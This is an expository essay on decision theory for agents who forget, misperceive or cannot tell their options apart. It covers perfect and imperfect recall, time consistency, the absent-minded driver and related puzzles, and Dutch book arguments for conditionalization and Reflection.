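# Decision theory for agents who forget, misperceive or cannot tell their options apart

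## What decision theory assumes about memory, perception and self-knowledge

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is not certain what its choices will lead to. Its central rule is to maximize expected value: for each option, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the largest sum. Most work on the rule assumes that the agent remembers what it knew and did, perceives its evidence correctly, and knows which options it has. Several of the theory's most useful results depend on those assumptions.

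People do not satisfy these assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* collects some of the evidence: short-term memory holds about seven items and perhaps only four, people remember details that never occurred, and sharp vision covers only a small part of the visual field. An agent that knows it will forget faces a different problem from one that will remember, so it may do badly by copying the other agent. This counts against defending the standard theory as a description of an ideal agent that real agents should come as close to as they can. Defenders can compare the ideal to a first model of motion, which leaves out friction, but physicists add friction in later models.

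### Expected value, states and acts

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the case these values and probabilities:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 (probability 0.9) | −8 (probability 0.1) |
| Does not study | 5 (probability 0.2) | −2 (probability 0.8) |

Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

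Each row of such a table is an act, each column is a state of the world, and each cell holds an outcome. This division comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the best-known account of choice under uncertainty. Savage treated an act f as a function that assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s. If u gives the value of an outcome and P(s) is the probability of state s, the expected value of f is the sum of u(f(s)) × P(s) over all states.

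In that formula the probability of a state does not vary with the act. This is harmless when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since umbrellas have no effect on rain, but it gives the wrong answer for the student. Not studying is better if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and also if she is going to fail (−2 against −8), so the formula always ranks not studying higher, even though whether she passes depends on what she does. Savage's theory therefore requires states that are independent of the acts. A smoker deciding whether to quit should not use "I live to 80" as a state; a suitable state would describe how the smoker's body reacts to tobacco, which is the same whether or not the smoker quits. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead weighted each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, as in the calculation under the table.

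A state can be independent of an act in two senses, and these lead to two rival theories. Evidential decision theory values an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it will perform the act, so it needs states that the act gives no evidence about. Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, so it needs states that the act does not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts, which produce one.

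The theories recommend the same choice to the student, but they recommend different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised. An agent can take a blue box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds £1,000. The blue box holds £1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. If the agent is 95% confident in the prediction, taking only the blue box has an evidential expected value of £950,000, against £51,000 for taking both. On the causal view, the agent should take both boxes, because their contents are already settled and taking both yields £1,000 more whatever they are. Philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years without agreeing.

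Savage's requirement that states of the world not depend on the agent's acts causes a different problem when memory fails. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, discuss an absent-minded driver who cannot tell one highway exit from the next. The driver can be uncertain about "I am at the second exit", as with a state of the world, but it can be true only if the driver did not turn off at the first exit, so it depends on the driver's own act.

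### Decision trees and strategies

The student makes one choice at one moment. Memory matters only when an agent learns or does something and has to choose later. Theorists model such cases with a decision tree, which starts from a single point and branches. At some points the agent picks the branch, and at others chance determines it with known probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome with a payoff. A point's history is the series of moves that leads to it.

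An information set is a group of points in a decision tree that the agent cannot tell apart when it has to choose. The agent knows which information set it is in, but not which point. The same actions must be available at every point in the set, because otherwise the agent could use the available actions to tell some of the points apart.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a used-car buyer who faces a good car or a lemon with equal probability and cannot see which. Suppose that buying a good car or declining a lemon is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Without an inspection, the buyer has one information set with two points, must do the same thing at both, and can expect 1/2. An inspection splits the set in two and raises the expected value to 1. Without the inspection, the buyer lacks information they never observed, but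 the tree represents forgotten information the same way, by putting several points into one information set.

A strategy is a full set of instructions for the tree. A pure strategy names one action for each information set, including those the agent will never reach if it follows the strategy. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies. The agent draws once, at the start, and follows the pure strategy it draws. A behavioral strategy gives each information set its own lottery over actions, and the agent draws again at every visit.

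Mixed and behavioral strategies can produce different results when an agent forgets. In an example from Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), someone chooses a password, L or R, and later has to repeat it after forgetting the first entry. Repeating L gives a payoff of 1, repeating R gives 2, and a mismatch gives 0. A mixed strategy can assign probability one half to "L both times" and one half to "R both times", and the entries will always match because a single draw settles both. No behavioral strategy can reproduce this, because it uses a separate lottery for each entry and can rule out mismatches only by never using one of the two passwords. A person who remembers the first entry can choose it by flipping a coin and then repeat it. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, with perfect recall, mixed and behavioral strategies can produce exactly the same distributions over outcomes.

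Randomizing seldom raises expected value. The value of a mixed strategy is an average of the values of the pure strategies in it, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A behavioral strategy cannot beat the best pure strategy either, as long as no course of events passes through the same information set twice. Expected value is then linear in the probability of each action, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best one.

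### Perfect recall

Piccione and Rubinstein define perfect recall in terms of the agent's experience. For a history h that leads to a decision point, exp(h) is the ordered list of the information sets the agent has met along h and the actions it took there, ending with its current information set. A decision problem has perfect recall if exp(h) = exp(h′) whenever h and h′ lie in the same information set. So if an agent with perfect recall cannot tell two decision points apart, its experience is the same at both.

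The car buyer passes this test because both points in the buyer's information set come with the same experience, which consists only of that information set. The forgetful password user, whose two information sets are d₁ and d₂, fails it because d₂ contains two different experiences, exp(L) = (d₁, L, d₂) and exp(R) = (d₁, R, d₂). Any problem that fails the test has imperfect recall. Absentmindedness is the special case in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once, so the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced this choice.

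*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) follows Klaus Ritzberger in splitting perfect recall into three independent conditions: the agent never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for it. The password user has forgotten an action. An absentminded agent cannot tell where it is in time, which is stranger and causes most of the difficulties.

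### Why perfect recall makes choice easy

An agent could make all its decisions at the planning stage, before the problem begins, or make each one at the action stage, when it has to act. Textbooks rarely discuss this distinction because it makes no difference for an agent with perfect recall.

A strategy is planning-optimal if no other strategy has a higher expected value at the planning stage. It is time consistent if the agent never reaches an information set where it would prefer a different strategy for the rest of the problem. To compare strategies at an information set, the agent needs beliefs about which point of the set it is at. Piccione and Rubinstein derive these beliefs from the strategy, giving each point a probability proportional to how often the strategy leads there. This adds the assumption that the agent remembers its strategy. Rubinstein notes that the model cannot represent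 an agent that forgets its strategy or forgets that it has changed it.

With perfect recall, a strategy is planning-optimal exactly when it is time consistent. Suppose a plan reaches some information set X with probability 0.3, and the agent finds a continuation there worth 10 more than the planned one. Because the agent remembers X, the information sets where it makes later choices can be reached only through X. It could therefore have put the better continuation in its original plan without changing what it does elsewhere, which would have raised the plan's value by 0.3 × 10 = 3. So the original plan was not optimal. Conversely, a time-consistent plan is optimal because chance alone determines the information set at which the agent makes its first choice. A plan's value is an average over these starting points (plus whatever happens if the agent never gets to choose), so a plan that is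 best from each of them is best overall.

The other result concerns changes at a single information set. An action is action-optimal if no other action would do better now, given the agent's beliefs about where it is and holding its behavior at all other points fixed. This condition is weaker than time consistency, which also rules out improvements from changing the whole remaining plan. With perfect recall, however, the weaker condition is enough to make a strategy planning-optimal, provided it holds at every information set, including those the strategy never reaches. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property.

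The password example shows how this works if the user can remember the first entry. A poor strategy is to enter L, then enter L again whatever happened. Changing only the first entry to R gives a mismatch and a payoff of 0, so the strategy looks stable. But the strategy never reaches the information set for the second entry after R, where entering R would give a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Once the user corrects that instruction, starting with R leads to 2 and starting with L leads to 1, so the user changes the first entry too. Working backward from the end of the tree finds the best strategy for the same reason.

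These assumptions bring two more simplifications. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) reports that a computer can find a planning-optimal strategy in polynomial time when recall is perfect. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none. The paper also compares causal and evidential ways of judging an action from inside an information set, which select the same strategies as long as there is no absentmindedness.

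### Three ways for the assumptions to fail

Rubinstein lists what economists assume about the "rational man": he has a clear picture of the problem, is fully aware of his alternatives, has complete preferences, can carry out any calculation, and does not change his choice when an option is redescribed in a logically equivalent way. A real agent can fall short of several of these assumptions, as well as the further assumption of perfect recall.

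Decision trees handle forgetting better than the other failures. An agent that forgets had information about the world or its own past actions but no longer has it when it chooses. Information sets can represent this, although the results of the last section may no longer hold.

An agent can also misread its situation. Information sets divide the points of a decision tree into separate cells, and the agent always knows which cell it is in (theorists call such information partitional). Piccione and Rubinstein mention a traveler who would recognize the first intersection on reaching it, but at the second thinks there is a 10% chance of being at the first. No division into separate cells can represent this traveler, whose problem is more a misreading of the available information than a lack of it.

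Finally, an agent may overlook something it could do, or be unable to tell its options apart, as when it knows that one of several buttons opens the door but not which one. Rubinstein's rational man "neither invents nor discovers new courses of actions". Unawareness of states and outcomes is a parallel case. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory separates people who do not suspect they are missing something from people who do. Only the second group can allow for what they might be missing when they choose, by estimating how likely it is to matter and how good or bad it might be.

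Real cases are not always easy to classify. A driver may not realize he is at the 17th exit because he has lost count, or, as Piccione and Rubinstein observe, because he has a perfect picture of every intersection in his mind and still cannot work out where he is. Both drivers have the same information set in the formal model, but better memory would help only the first.

### Three tests of a coherent analysis

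When its assumptions about memory, perception and self-knowledge hold, expected value theory has three properties that are easy to take for granted. Once an assumption fails, we can use each property as a test.

An analysis of a decision problem should give an answer. With perfect recall, a finite tree always has one, because it has finitely many pure strategies and at least one of them has the highest expected value. If several tie, any will do. But there may be no stable answer when an agent's beliefs about where it is in the tree depend on what it intends to do. The agent may settle on an act, update its beliefs, find that a different act now looks better, and keep cycling between acts in this way.

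Planning and acting should agree, though some disagreements pose no problem for the theory. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the sirens' song would change what he wanted, and explaining a conflict between his earlier and later preferences requires no new theory of choice. Disagreement is troubling when the agent's preferences stay the same, it learns nothing it did not expect to learn, and it still wants to abandon its plan. Requiring the agent to follow the plan regardless makes its actions match the plan, but does not resolve the conflict if its own assessment when it acts favors something else. The agent should reach the same conclusion when it assesses its options separately at each stage.

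Following the analysis should not lead to a sure loss. The usual check is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone has a credence of 0.51 that a claim is true and 0.51 that it is false. This person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. The two bets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1. The bookmaker must need no information about the world that the person lacks, other than the person's credences, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent.

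An agent with perfect recall and credences that obey the laws of probability avoids a sure loss if it maximizes expected value. It can always refuse every bet, which is better than a sure loss, so a planning-optimal strategy never guarantees one. Because planning and acting agree, the agent also won't reach a sure loss by deciding on bets one at a time. However, the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that bets spread over time can guarantee a loss for an agent that plans to learn by any rule other than conditionalization, which sets each new credence equal to the old credence conditional on the evidence received. Conditionalization covers only gaining evidence, so it doesn't tell an agent how to revise its credences when it forgets evidence.

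## Forgetting what one knew or did

An agent sees how a fair coin lands and then either stops, for a payoff of 2, or goes on. If it goes on, it forgets how the coin landed and has to guess l or r. After heads, the payoff is 3 for l and −6 for r; after tails, it is −2 for l and 4 for r. The agent forgets a fact it needs, but it is not absentminded, because it never reaches the same information set twice.

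Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call this the match-nature game and credit it to Piccione and Rubinstein, whose Example 2 has the same form. These are the agent's main plans:

| After heads | After tails | Guess | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Go on | r | (2 + 4)/2 = 3 |
| Go on | Stop | l | (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 |
| Stop | Stop | (never guesses) | 2 |
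| Go on | Go on | l | (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 |
| Go on | Go on | r | (−6 + 4)/2 = −1 |

Randomizing cannot improve on the best of these, because the agent is not absentminded. With perfect recall, it would go on both times, guess correctly and get 3.5.

### A good plan that the agent wants to leave

Suppose the agent adopts the best plan and the coin lands heads. Under the plan it stops and gets 2, but going on and guessing l would get it 3. Its values haven't changed and it has learned only what it expected to learn, but it now prefers a different strategy for the rest of the problem. The plan is therefore planning-optimal but not time consistent. No other plan is time consistent either, because the agent always does best to go on and guess l after heads and to go on and guess r after tails, and no strategy contains both guesses.

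With perfect recall, the agent could have included this improvement in its original plan without losing anything elsewhere. Here it cannot, because it may reach the guess after either heads or tails, without remembering which. Planning to guess l gains 1 after heads (3 instead of 2) but loses 2 after tails, where the agent then does best to stop for 2 instead of going on for 4. The agent counts both effects when it plans, but only the gain matters to it once it has seen heads.

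An agent that remembers its plan also knows more than the decision tree suggests. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, point out that the best plan is to continue only after tails, so an agent that finds itself guessing can infer that the coin landed tails. They ask in what sense the two guessing points, one after heads and one after tails, still belong to one information set.

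This inference fails if the agent forgets the plan as well. It could work out the best plan afresh, but doing so is safe only if there is a single best plan. Suppose l pays −6 and r pays 3 after tails, so the two halves of the problem mirror each other. Two plans, one with each guess, now tie at 2.5, and the agent cannot tell which it adopted. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop both times and take 2.

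### Whether the agent can change its later choice

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, denies that the agent's preference after heads counts against the best plan. The agent wants to go on and guess l, but it then controls only whether it goes on. When it guesses, it will have no evidence that it left the plan, so it will infer that the coin landed tails and guess r, for a payoff of −6. The point is easier to see in a team where one player sees the coin and a partner guesses. If the first player goes on after heads, the partner will take this as a sign of tails.

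Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker requirement, constrained time consistency. A plan satisfies it if the agent cannot gain by changing its action at any information set the plan can reach, assuming it will follow the plan at all the others. The agent may also revise its instructions for information sets the plan never reaches, since arriving at one would show that it had left the plan. The requirement is equivalent to ordinary time consistency when recall is perfect, and every planning-optimal strategy meets it even when recall is imperfect. In the coin problem, the agent no longer wants to go on after heads, because it expects to guess r.

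The freedom to revise unreached instructions is harder to defend. The plan of always stopping never reaches the guess, so under Battigalli's definition the agent may go on after heads and expect to guess l, and the plan therefore fails the definition. But when the agent comes to guess, it will know only that it left the plan, not whether it did so after heads or after tails. Battigalli writes that the agent "may at least hope" to signal a new plan to its later self, and grants that how reasonable this hope is depends on the payoffs.

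Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accept the proposal for teams that cannot communicate well, but they object that an agent can forget information and still remember an instruction. An officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send an order to fire. Someone may also forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion they drew from it. Such an agent could see heads, decide on l, and continue with that decision in mind.

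If the agent can do this, it can also plan to do it. Its best plan is then to go on in both cases, remembering "l" after heads and "r" after tails. This plan is worth 3.5, and the agent never wants to abandon it. The original tree rules this plan out, because the agent must make the same guess at both points of an information set. Planning and acting therefore conflict only if we let the agent carry an instruction forward when it reviews its plan but not when it makes the plan. This makes the coin problem less of a threat to expected value theory than it first seems. In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein say that a complete model should specify whether the agent can choose when to decide, and how far it can use what it knows now to influence the later choice.

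Halpern and Pass build such a model by making memory part of what the agent chooses. The agent picks a program to act for it, and the program's internal states determine what the agent can tell apart. Computation reduces the agent's utility, so if remembering reduces it enough, the agent may rationally pick a program that forgets. Changing course partway through amounts to running a program that behaves one way up to that point and another way afterward. The agent could have picked that combined program at the start, with all of its computation counted against utility. Under natural assumptions about how computation reduces utility, Halpern and Pass prove that what is best when planning is also best when acting.

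### Bad plans that survive review

Imperfect recall also causes the opposite problem, in which the agent finds no reason to change a poor plan. In the coin problem, the plan of going on after heads, stopping after tails and guessing l is worth 2.5. After tails, the agent would gain by going on only if it were going to guess r, but it expects to guess l. If it comes to guess, it infers that the coin landed heads, so l is correct. Each choice is best given the others, and the plan is constrained time consistent, although the agent could have had 3 by coordinating its earlier and later choices.

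The forgetful password user has the same difficulty. Entering L twice gives a payoff of 1, entering R twice gives 2, and a mismatch gives 0, so a user who plans to enter L twice can't improve the plan by changing only one entry. Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem of this form, their Example 3, to show that the "no single improvement" property fails with imperfect recall, which means an agent can be action-optimal at every information set and still have an inferior plan.

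If the password user reviews both entries together before making the first, they compare L twice with R twice and switch, so the inferior plan is not time consistent. But Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 6 shows that an agent with an inferior plan can review all the remaining choices and still have no reason to switch. The following story has the same structure, with payoffs chosen for illustration.

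A courier has to pass a red checkpoint and a blue one, and a coin toss that he does not see determines which comes first. At each checkpoint he can turn back or go on, but he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Turning back at the first checkpoint he meets is worth 2, turning back at the second is worth −2, and passing both is worth 1. The best plan is to turn back at the first checkpoint he meets, whatever its color, which guarantees 2.

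Suppose he has instead planned to pass both. When he reaches the red checkpoint, he thinks it equally likely to be his first or his second. Turning back now has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. Going on now and turning back at any later checkpoint has an expected value of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Sticking to the plan is worth 1, so he goes on. The same calculation applies at the blue checkpoint. His plan is therefore time consistent, although it is worth half as much as the best one.

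The best plan is also time consistent. A courier who plans to turn back at either color knows, when he reaches a checkpoint, that it is his first. His plan determines his beliefs about where he is, and each plan leads to beliefs that support it. By the time he reviews the worse plan, he may already have passed the point where turning back was worth 2. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, traces such failures to the difference between choosing what is best for the rest of a problem and choosing what is best for the whole problem.

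### When planning and acting still agree

Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2 identifies a class of problems in which neither failure of time consistency occurs. These are problems without absentmindedness in which, whenever two histories lead to the same information set and first diverge at a chance move, the agent has met the same information sets along both. In such problems, a strategy is planning-optimal exactly when it is time consistent. The condition still allows the agent to forget which actions it took.

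The coin problem fails this condition because one history that leads to the guess passes through the information set for heads and the other passes through the one for tails. The courier's problem also fails it, because he may reach the red checkpoint directly or after passing the blue one. The password problem has no chance moves, so it satisfies the condition, and its only time-consistent plan is the best one.

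To prove the result, suppose that a planning-optimal strategy is not time consistent, so that at some information set X the agent prefers a new continuation. With enough extra memory to know at every later choice whether it has passed through X, the agent could use the new continuation after X and the old plan everywhere else. This combined strategy would be worth more than the old plan alone, and some pure strategy in the problem with this extra memory is worth at least as much as the combined one.

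The agent can follow that pure strategy without the extra memory. If it originally could not tell apart two points, one that comes after X and one that does not, then by the condition their histories diverged at one of the agent's own choices rather than at a chance move. A pure strategy takes only one branch at that choice, so the agent can reach at most one of the points. One instruction is therefore enough for the original information set, and the old plan was not optimal.

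For the other direction, the condition ensures that an information set where the agent may be making its first choice contains no later choices. Chance alone then determines where the agent starts, so a plan that is best from every starting point is best overall.

Kline describes this result in terms of occurrence memory, in which an agent remembers everything it observed but may forget what it did. He had earlier proved that planning-optimal and time-consistent strategies still coincide under a weaker condition called A-loss recall. This condition requires that, for any two points the agent cannot tell apart, either its past experience is the same at both, or there is an earlier information set at which it took one action on the way to the first point and a different action on the way to the second. In *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) explain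 that under A-loss recall every loss of information can be traced to a forgotten action.

Suppose a traveler chooses between a coast road and a mountain road, reads a sign found only on that road, and later remembers neither the road nor the sign. The traveler has forgotten an observation but still has A-loss recall, because forgetting the choice of road explains the loss. The agent in the coin problem does not have A-loss recall. It goes on after both heads and tails, so forgetting its action cannot explain why it can no longer tell the two apart.

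A traveler who remembers planning to take the coast road can work out which sign they must have read. More generally, Čermák and colleagues prove that when an agent with A-loss recall follows a pure strategy, all the points it can reach within any one information set share the same experience. They also prove that such an agent can carry out every pure plan it could carry out with perfect recall. A lone agent therefore loses nothing by this kind of forgetting, provided it remembers its plan. A computer can find the agent's best plan in polynomial time, as it can with perfect recall.

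The agent still has to review the whole of the remaining plan. The password user has A-loss recall, yet changing only one entry does not improve the plan of entering L twice. Čermák and colleagues obscure this point by describing time consistency as choosing the best action at each information set separately.

Without A-loss recall, even a full review may not lead to the best plan. In an example from Kline, chance moves first and then the agent makes its choices. Only one plan is best for the remainder at every information set, given beliefs consistent with the plan, but it is worth 3/2 while another plan is worth 2.

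### What more information or memory is worth

Better information or memory never lowers the value of the best plan for an agent that acts alone, because the agent can still follow any plan it had before. Either one splits information sets into smaller ones, and the agent can give the same instruction for each part.

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove that memory doesn't raise the value of the best plan if a problem has neither chance moves nor absentmindedness. In such a problem a pure strategy leads along a single path, so an agent that knows its strategy knows everything that will happen. The password user can get 2 with or without remembering the first entry.

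Chance moves can make memory very valuable. In one of the paper's examples, chance picks one of n actions with equal probability, and an agent called Dory has to copy it twice. She sees the chosen action before her first attempt but has forgotten it by the second. Her payoff is 1 if both copies are right and 0 otherwise. She always gets 1 with perfect recall, but without it she has to guess on the second attempt, so her expected payoff is 1/n. Perfect recall therefore multiplies her expected payoff by n, which can be arbitrarily large.

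In 2026 Berker and colleagues found an exact formula, for problems without absentmindedness, for the largest factor by which better information can multiply an agent's expected value over all possible nonnegative payoffs. Suppose the better-informed agent could follow a plan that might lead to several outcomes. Two of these outcomes conflict if they require different actions at the same information set of the less informed agent, who can then aim for only one of them. In the coin problem, a correct guess after heads conflicts with a correct guess after tails. Remembering the coin can therefore at most double the agent's expected value for any nonnegative payoffs.

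Memory can also multiply expected value by a factor that isn't a whole number. Suppose there are five equally likely cases, each with one winning outcome, and the outcomes form a circle in which each conflicts only with its two neighbors. A forgetful agent can't aim for two conflicting outcomes. It can therefore aim for at most two of the five, because any three would include a pair of neighbors, while an agent that remembers enough can win in all five cases. With equal prizes, memory multiplies the expected value by 5/2. In general, the maximum factor is the largest fractional chromatic number among the better-informed agent's plans. For each plan, this is the number of conflict-free groups needed to cover all its outcomes, when groups can count in fractions.

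For an agent with perfect recall, the corresponding maximum gain from learning everything it does not know is always a whole number. This gain is also easier to compute than the maximum gain from restoring lost memory, unless two levels of computational difficulty that theorists generally expect to differ are the same.

These results assume that the agent finds its best plan. An agent that improves its plan by changing only one instruction at a time can end up worse off with more memory. Suppose it acts twice, and the payoff is 1 for L followed by L, a tiny positive amount for R followed by L, and 0 otherwise. If the agent forgets its first action, the only plan that no single change improves is L both times. If it remembers, it may settle on starting with R, then playing L after R or R after L. Changing only the first action to L would reduce the payoff to 0, because the agent would then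 play R. Correcting only the instruction for what to do after L would gain nothing, because the agent starts with R.

If the agent has perfect recall, testing the unreached instructions as well removes the problem, as it did for the password user. Berker and colleagues, who use an example of this kind, show that this remedy can fail when the agent gains some memory but still lacks perfect recall. It may then accept an inferior plan that it would have rejected when it remembered less.

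Forgetting can be profitable when other people are involved. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days without knowing what the customer is willing to pay, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day will charge more on the second if the customer bought. The customer anticipates this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who is known to forget the customer charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the two days. In Wittbrodt's *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2026), a negotiator who cannot tell whether the deadline has arrived can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum. The other side may make concessions to avoid a breakdown, although the talks can also drag on or fail.

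## Updating beliefs when memory may fail

In the coin problem, an agent that remembered its plan could work out what it had forgotten. Most forgotten facts can't be recovered this way. A person who forgets such a fact still needs some credence (degree of belief) in it, but the standard rules for revising credences handle this case badly.

### Conditionalization and Reflection

Conditionalization applies when an agent learns E and nothing stronger. If P₀ gives the agent's credences before learning E and P₁ gives them afterward, the rule requires P₁(H) = P₀(H | E) for every claim H. Suppose a passenger thinks a train is 75% likely to be late if it snows. If the passenger then learns only that it has snowed, they should become 75% confident that the train will be late.

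David Lewis defended the rule with a Dutch book. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives a version whose numbers we can apply to the train. The passenger has a credence of 0.5 in snow and 0.75 in a late train given snow, but on seeing snow will move to 0.65. A bookmaker offers two bets in advance and a third only if it snows:

| | Snow, train late | Snow, train on time | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|
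| Bet 1 | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3 | −$35 | +$65 | (no offer) |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Every bet has an expected value of zero by the passenger's credences at the time of the offer. For example, the expected value of bet 3 is 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0. The bookmaker adds a cent to each offer to make it attractive, and the passenger loses almost $5 whatever happens.

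The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a second rule, Reflection, in 1984. It requires P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n, so an agent that is sure it will later have credence n in H should have that credence already. If the agent is unsure, its current credence should be the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In Hedden's example, an envelope on your desk holds the results of your blood test. If you learn that reading them will make you optimistic about your health, Reflection requires you to be optimistic now.

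The same three bets work against someone who violates Reflection. In this version, "I will later have credence 0.65 that the train will be late" replaces "snow", and the passenger's present credence in a late train, given that claim, is 0.75. The passenger again loses $5 either way. Van Fraassen concluded that agents should follow both rules.

### Two cases of lost certainty

In a case from William Talbott, a diner is certain that he is eating spaghetti. He knows that in a year he will have forgotten this meal and will remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten, so his credence that he ate it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires his credence to be 0.1 now, while he is eating the spaghetti.

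Conditionalization gives the wrong answer a year later, because it requires the diner to stay certain of a dinner he can't remember. If P₀(H) = 1, then P₀(H | E) = 1 for any E the agent thought possible, so conditionalizing can never lower a certainty.

In an example from Frank Arntzenius, a traveler is going to Shangri-La. The city's guardians toss a fair coin and send him by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if tails. If he goes by the mountains, he keeps his memories of them. If he goes by the sea, the guardians replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains when he reaches the gate. He knows all this in advance.

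If the coin lands heads, the traveler sees the mountains on the road, so he is certain of heads. On arrival he seems to remember the mountains, but he would seem to remember them after tails too, so the memory is no evidence either way and his credence should drop to 1/2. This drop violates conditionalization, because he has learned nothing new about his route. His earlier certainty also violates reflection, because he knew on the road that his credence would soon be 1/2.

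Unlike the diner, whose memory fades, the traveler has a genuine and complete memory of the mountains. He has lost only the ability to tell it from a false one, so making it more vivid wouldn't help him.

### Betting against the traveler

A bookmaker can profit from the traveler's change of mind. In the mountains, the bookmaker sells him a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The traveler is certain that it did, so he expects to gain 10 cents. On arrival, the bookmaker gives him 60 cents in return for a promise to pay $1 if the coin landed heads. His credence in heads is now 1/2, so he expects the promise to cost him 50 cents and again expects to gain 10. The two $1 payments cancel, so he loses 30 cents however the coin landed. If the traveler goes by sea, the bookmaker makes the same offers about tails.

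Each decision is correct by the traveler's credences, and those credences fit the evidence he has at the time. Even if he knows on the road that he will lose 40 cents on the later promise, he still does better to buy the ticket, because it gains him 10 cents and he will make the promise either way. Hedden compares such cases to a Prisoner's Dilemma between an earlier and a later self. Each self does better by accepting its own bet whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had accepted.

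However, the bookmaker has to know how the coin landed to choose between the offers about heads and tails on arrival, and the traveler no longer knows this. A bookmaker who had to make the same offer after either route could not guarantee a profit. The traveler would have a credence of 1/2 in heads both before departure and on arrival, and he could not lose a bet made on the road, where he knows how the coin landed. His bets together would therefore have an expected value of at least zero, judged before departure, which rules out a sure loss.

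In *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, Bradley (2024) defends forgetful agents on similar grounds. Bradley calls a Dutch book spread over time explicit if, whenever the agent bets, it knows the terms of all the other bets and that the bets together guarantee a loss. If the traveler knows on arrival that a promise about heads would complete such a set, he can infer that he earlier bet on heads. He should then defer to his earlier, better-informed self and refuse. The diner can protect himself in the same way.

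This defense does not cover someone who undergoes an irrational conversion that they foresaw, and who afterward regards their earlier self as the irrational one. Neither self defers to the other, so a bookmaker can announce every bet in advance and still win. The traveler's two selves, by contrast, agree about which of them knew more, so his loss resembles losing to a better-informed opponent and is no sign of incoherence.

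### Rules for agents who lose no information

We could keep both rules but apply them only to agents who lose no information. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) restricts Reflection to agents who are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Given some idealizing assumptions, the restricted rule follows from the laws of probability. Neither the diner nor the traveler has this certainty, so neither has to lower his credence in advance.

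For agents who doubt their future beliefs, Briggs adds a correction: P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r − D, where D is how far the agent expects r to exceed the credence that its future evidence would justify by its present standards. The diner expects a credence of 0.1 where 1 would be justified, so D is −0.9 and his present credence stays at 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. For the traveler, D is −0.5 and the result is again 1. The formula is a theorem of probability, so it holds for any coherent agent, but the agent still has to estimate how far to trust its later self.

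Briggs also has to explain why the Dutch book for conditionalization succeeds if the one for Reflection fails. Briggs proposes taking the bets an agent actually accepts and checking how they would turn out in other possible situations, including those where the agent would have bet differently. Suppose the passenger's later credence is not 0.65, so the bookmaker never offers bet 3. Bets 1 and 2 lose $5, but they would have gained $30 if the later credence had been 0.65 and the train late. Because the bets don't lose in every situation, Briggs concludes that violating Reflection shows only self-doubt, a suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent.

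When testing conditionalization, Briggs assumes that the agent cannot mistake its evidence and considers only situations that fit what the agent has learned, in all of which the bets lose. Without this restriction, the bets would not always lose, since bets 1 and 2 would gain $30 if it snowed and the train was late. Mahtani disputes Briggs's test in *Diachronic Dutch Books*. Even if the test works, the case for Reflection may not depend on betting, since van Fraassen (1995) defended a more general version without using Dutch books.

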